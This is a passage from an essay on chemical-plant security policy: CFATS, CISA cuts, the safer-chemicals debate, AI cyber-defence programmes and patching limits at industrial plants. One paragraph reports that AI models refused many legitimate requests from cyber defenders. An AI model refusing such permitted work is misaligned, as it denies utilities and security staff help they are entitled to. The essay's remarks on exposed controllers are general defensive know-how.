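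The companies GAO interviewed missed the programme's staff checks most. CISA compared about 500,000 people with the government's terrorist watchlist and found 13 matches, or about one in 38,000. The checks cost roughly $500,000 a year for eight years, or about $300,000 per match. A match doesn't prove that the person planned an attack. But an insider can give an attacker physical access and unwritten knowledge, which an AI can't provide, so the checks address a risk that most AI safeguards don't. GAO wants CISA to offer the checks again on a voluntary basis, but the department that oversees CISA disagreed.

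Voluntary help has shrunk too. CISA had 214 people working on chemical security in 2024 and 52 a year later. It has stopped most of its on-site assessments and reduced its help with cyber incidents. In February 2025 it drafted a new assessment of the risks to the industry, but it has put the draft on hold, and the last finished assessment dates from 2015.

Britain's Control of Major Accident HazardsRegulations apply whatever the cause of an accident. Operators of the most dangerous sites must show in a written report that they have taken all necessary measures to prevent a major accident and limit its effects. Inspectors also examine the cybersecurity of the control systems. The rules have no expiry date, but there is little public evidence on whether they make British plants harder to hack. The safety regulator also advises local councils on whether to allow new homes near such sites, and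 limiting how many people live nearby would save lives after any kind of release.

### The dispute over safer chemicals

CFATS was a compromise. After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, Senator Jon Corzine proposed a law that would have made plants use safer chemicals or keep smaller stocks where possible. Barab, a former deputy head of the US workplace safety agency, writes on the blog Confined Space that a Senate committee passed the bill unanimously. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main lobby group, then spent millions to defeat it. The industry argued that a mandate would drive American chemical companies out of business, and that plants were already dealing with the problem. Congress chose security measures instead.

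CFATS probably still gave owners a mild reason to keep less of their dangerous chemicals, which they lost when the programme ended. CISA decided which plants were high-risk mainly by the quantity and concentration of their chemicals, so an owner could escape the rules by reducing them.

Barab's account is one-sided, and the industry has a better case than it suggests. Some chemicals have no substitute, smaller stocks can require more deliveries, and a regulator who doesn't know the process may order a change that moves the danger elsewhere.

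Whether a change like this saves lives depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose a plant could cut the deaths in its worst case from 100 to 10, but the extra deliveries would kill one person every 50 years. The change would save lives overall only if the worst case would otherwise happen more than once every 4,500 years. If accidents would cause it only once in a million years, the industry is right to object. If sabotage raises the risk to once in 1,000 years, the change would prevent more than four times as many deaths as it caused. Much of the old argument therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows and that AI has probably increased.

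The rules on preventing accidents have also kept changing. After an explosion at a fertiliser business in West, Texas, killed 15 people in 2013, the Obama administration strengthened them. The first Trump administration weakened them. In 2024 the Biden administration required some plants to study safer technologies and, in certain cases, adopt them. According to Barab, by the summer of 2026 the second Trump administration had suspended that rule and was about to replace it with a much weaker one.

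These reversals are themselves a problem. The rules have changed direction about four times in ten years, so a company deciding whether to rebuild a process for the next 30 years may reasonably wait for the next change.

The 2024 approach seems the best of these, because it made engineers look for a safer design but left them some choice of method. Barab's main example of a safer design is replacing hydrofluoric acid, which about 40 American refineries still use although alternatives exist.

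### AI for defenders

While CISA has been cutting its services, AI companies have begun to offer their own. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), which OpenAI published on the day it released Astra, announced $1 billion of help for water and power utilities, local governments, small banks and others. OpenAI hopes they will use it within six months. The help consists of credits, access and training, not cash, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. Even if all of it went to water and wastewater systems, each would get less than $7,000 worth.

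The kind of help utilities get may matter more than the amount. An AI model can find a weak setting or explain an old program, but a utility with an exposed controller may mostly need someone to drive out and reconfigure it. OpenAI has started a pilot with MS-ISAC, a security-sharing body for state and local governments, that combines its models with hands-on support. It also says utilities it helped after the water attacks found and fixed problems without interrupting service. OpenAI sells these products and hasn't said how many utilities or problems were involved.

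Anthropic runs a similar programme called Project Glasswing. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a public project, Stormbreaker, which tests AI models on simulated power and OT systems. Stormbreaker makes a task steadily harder until the model fails. A utility could use the results to judge how far to trust an AI defender and what an AI attacker might be able to do.

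Safeguards against misuse can also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that AI models have refused many of defenders' legitimate requests. OpenAI has responded by giving vetted users special versions, most recently *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. A small utility that has never applied for access still gets the restricted model, even though criminals can use open-weight models without restrictions. Making approval easy to get may matter as much to such utilities as subsidies.

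### Attack and defence when equipment lasts for decades

AI that finds and fixes flaws helps a plant less than an office, because the plant often has to wait for its next outage to install the fixes. A plant with one outage a year has a 33 to 58 percent chance of having it in the 4 to 7 months before open-weight models catch up. A device whose maker no longer supports it may never get a fix.

Finding flaws faster can even leave a plant with a growing backlog of unfixed ones. Suppose AI raises the number of flaws that people find in a plant's equipment from 5 a year to 50, and the engineers can install 10 fixes at each yearly outage. They used to keep up, but now the backlog grows by 40 flaws a year. Meserole suggests that AI could rewrite old software in safer programming languages. At a plant, though, testing the new program on a running process would take much longer than writing it.

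Fixing every flaw may not be the best use of engineers' time. Many old controllers accept commands from anyone who can connect to them, so an attacker doesn't need to exploit a flaw. One well-maintained gateway can protect dozens of these controllers, and staff can usually update it without stopping the process. AI could help defenders by monitoring the gateway and checking for forgotten connections.

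Attackers will probably gain more from AI than plants do over the next few years, at least where old devices are easy to reach. But the long life of plant equipment also helps defenders. A mechanical relief valve or a smaller tank installed now should protect people from the AI models of 2046 about as well as from today's, if the owner maintains it.
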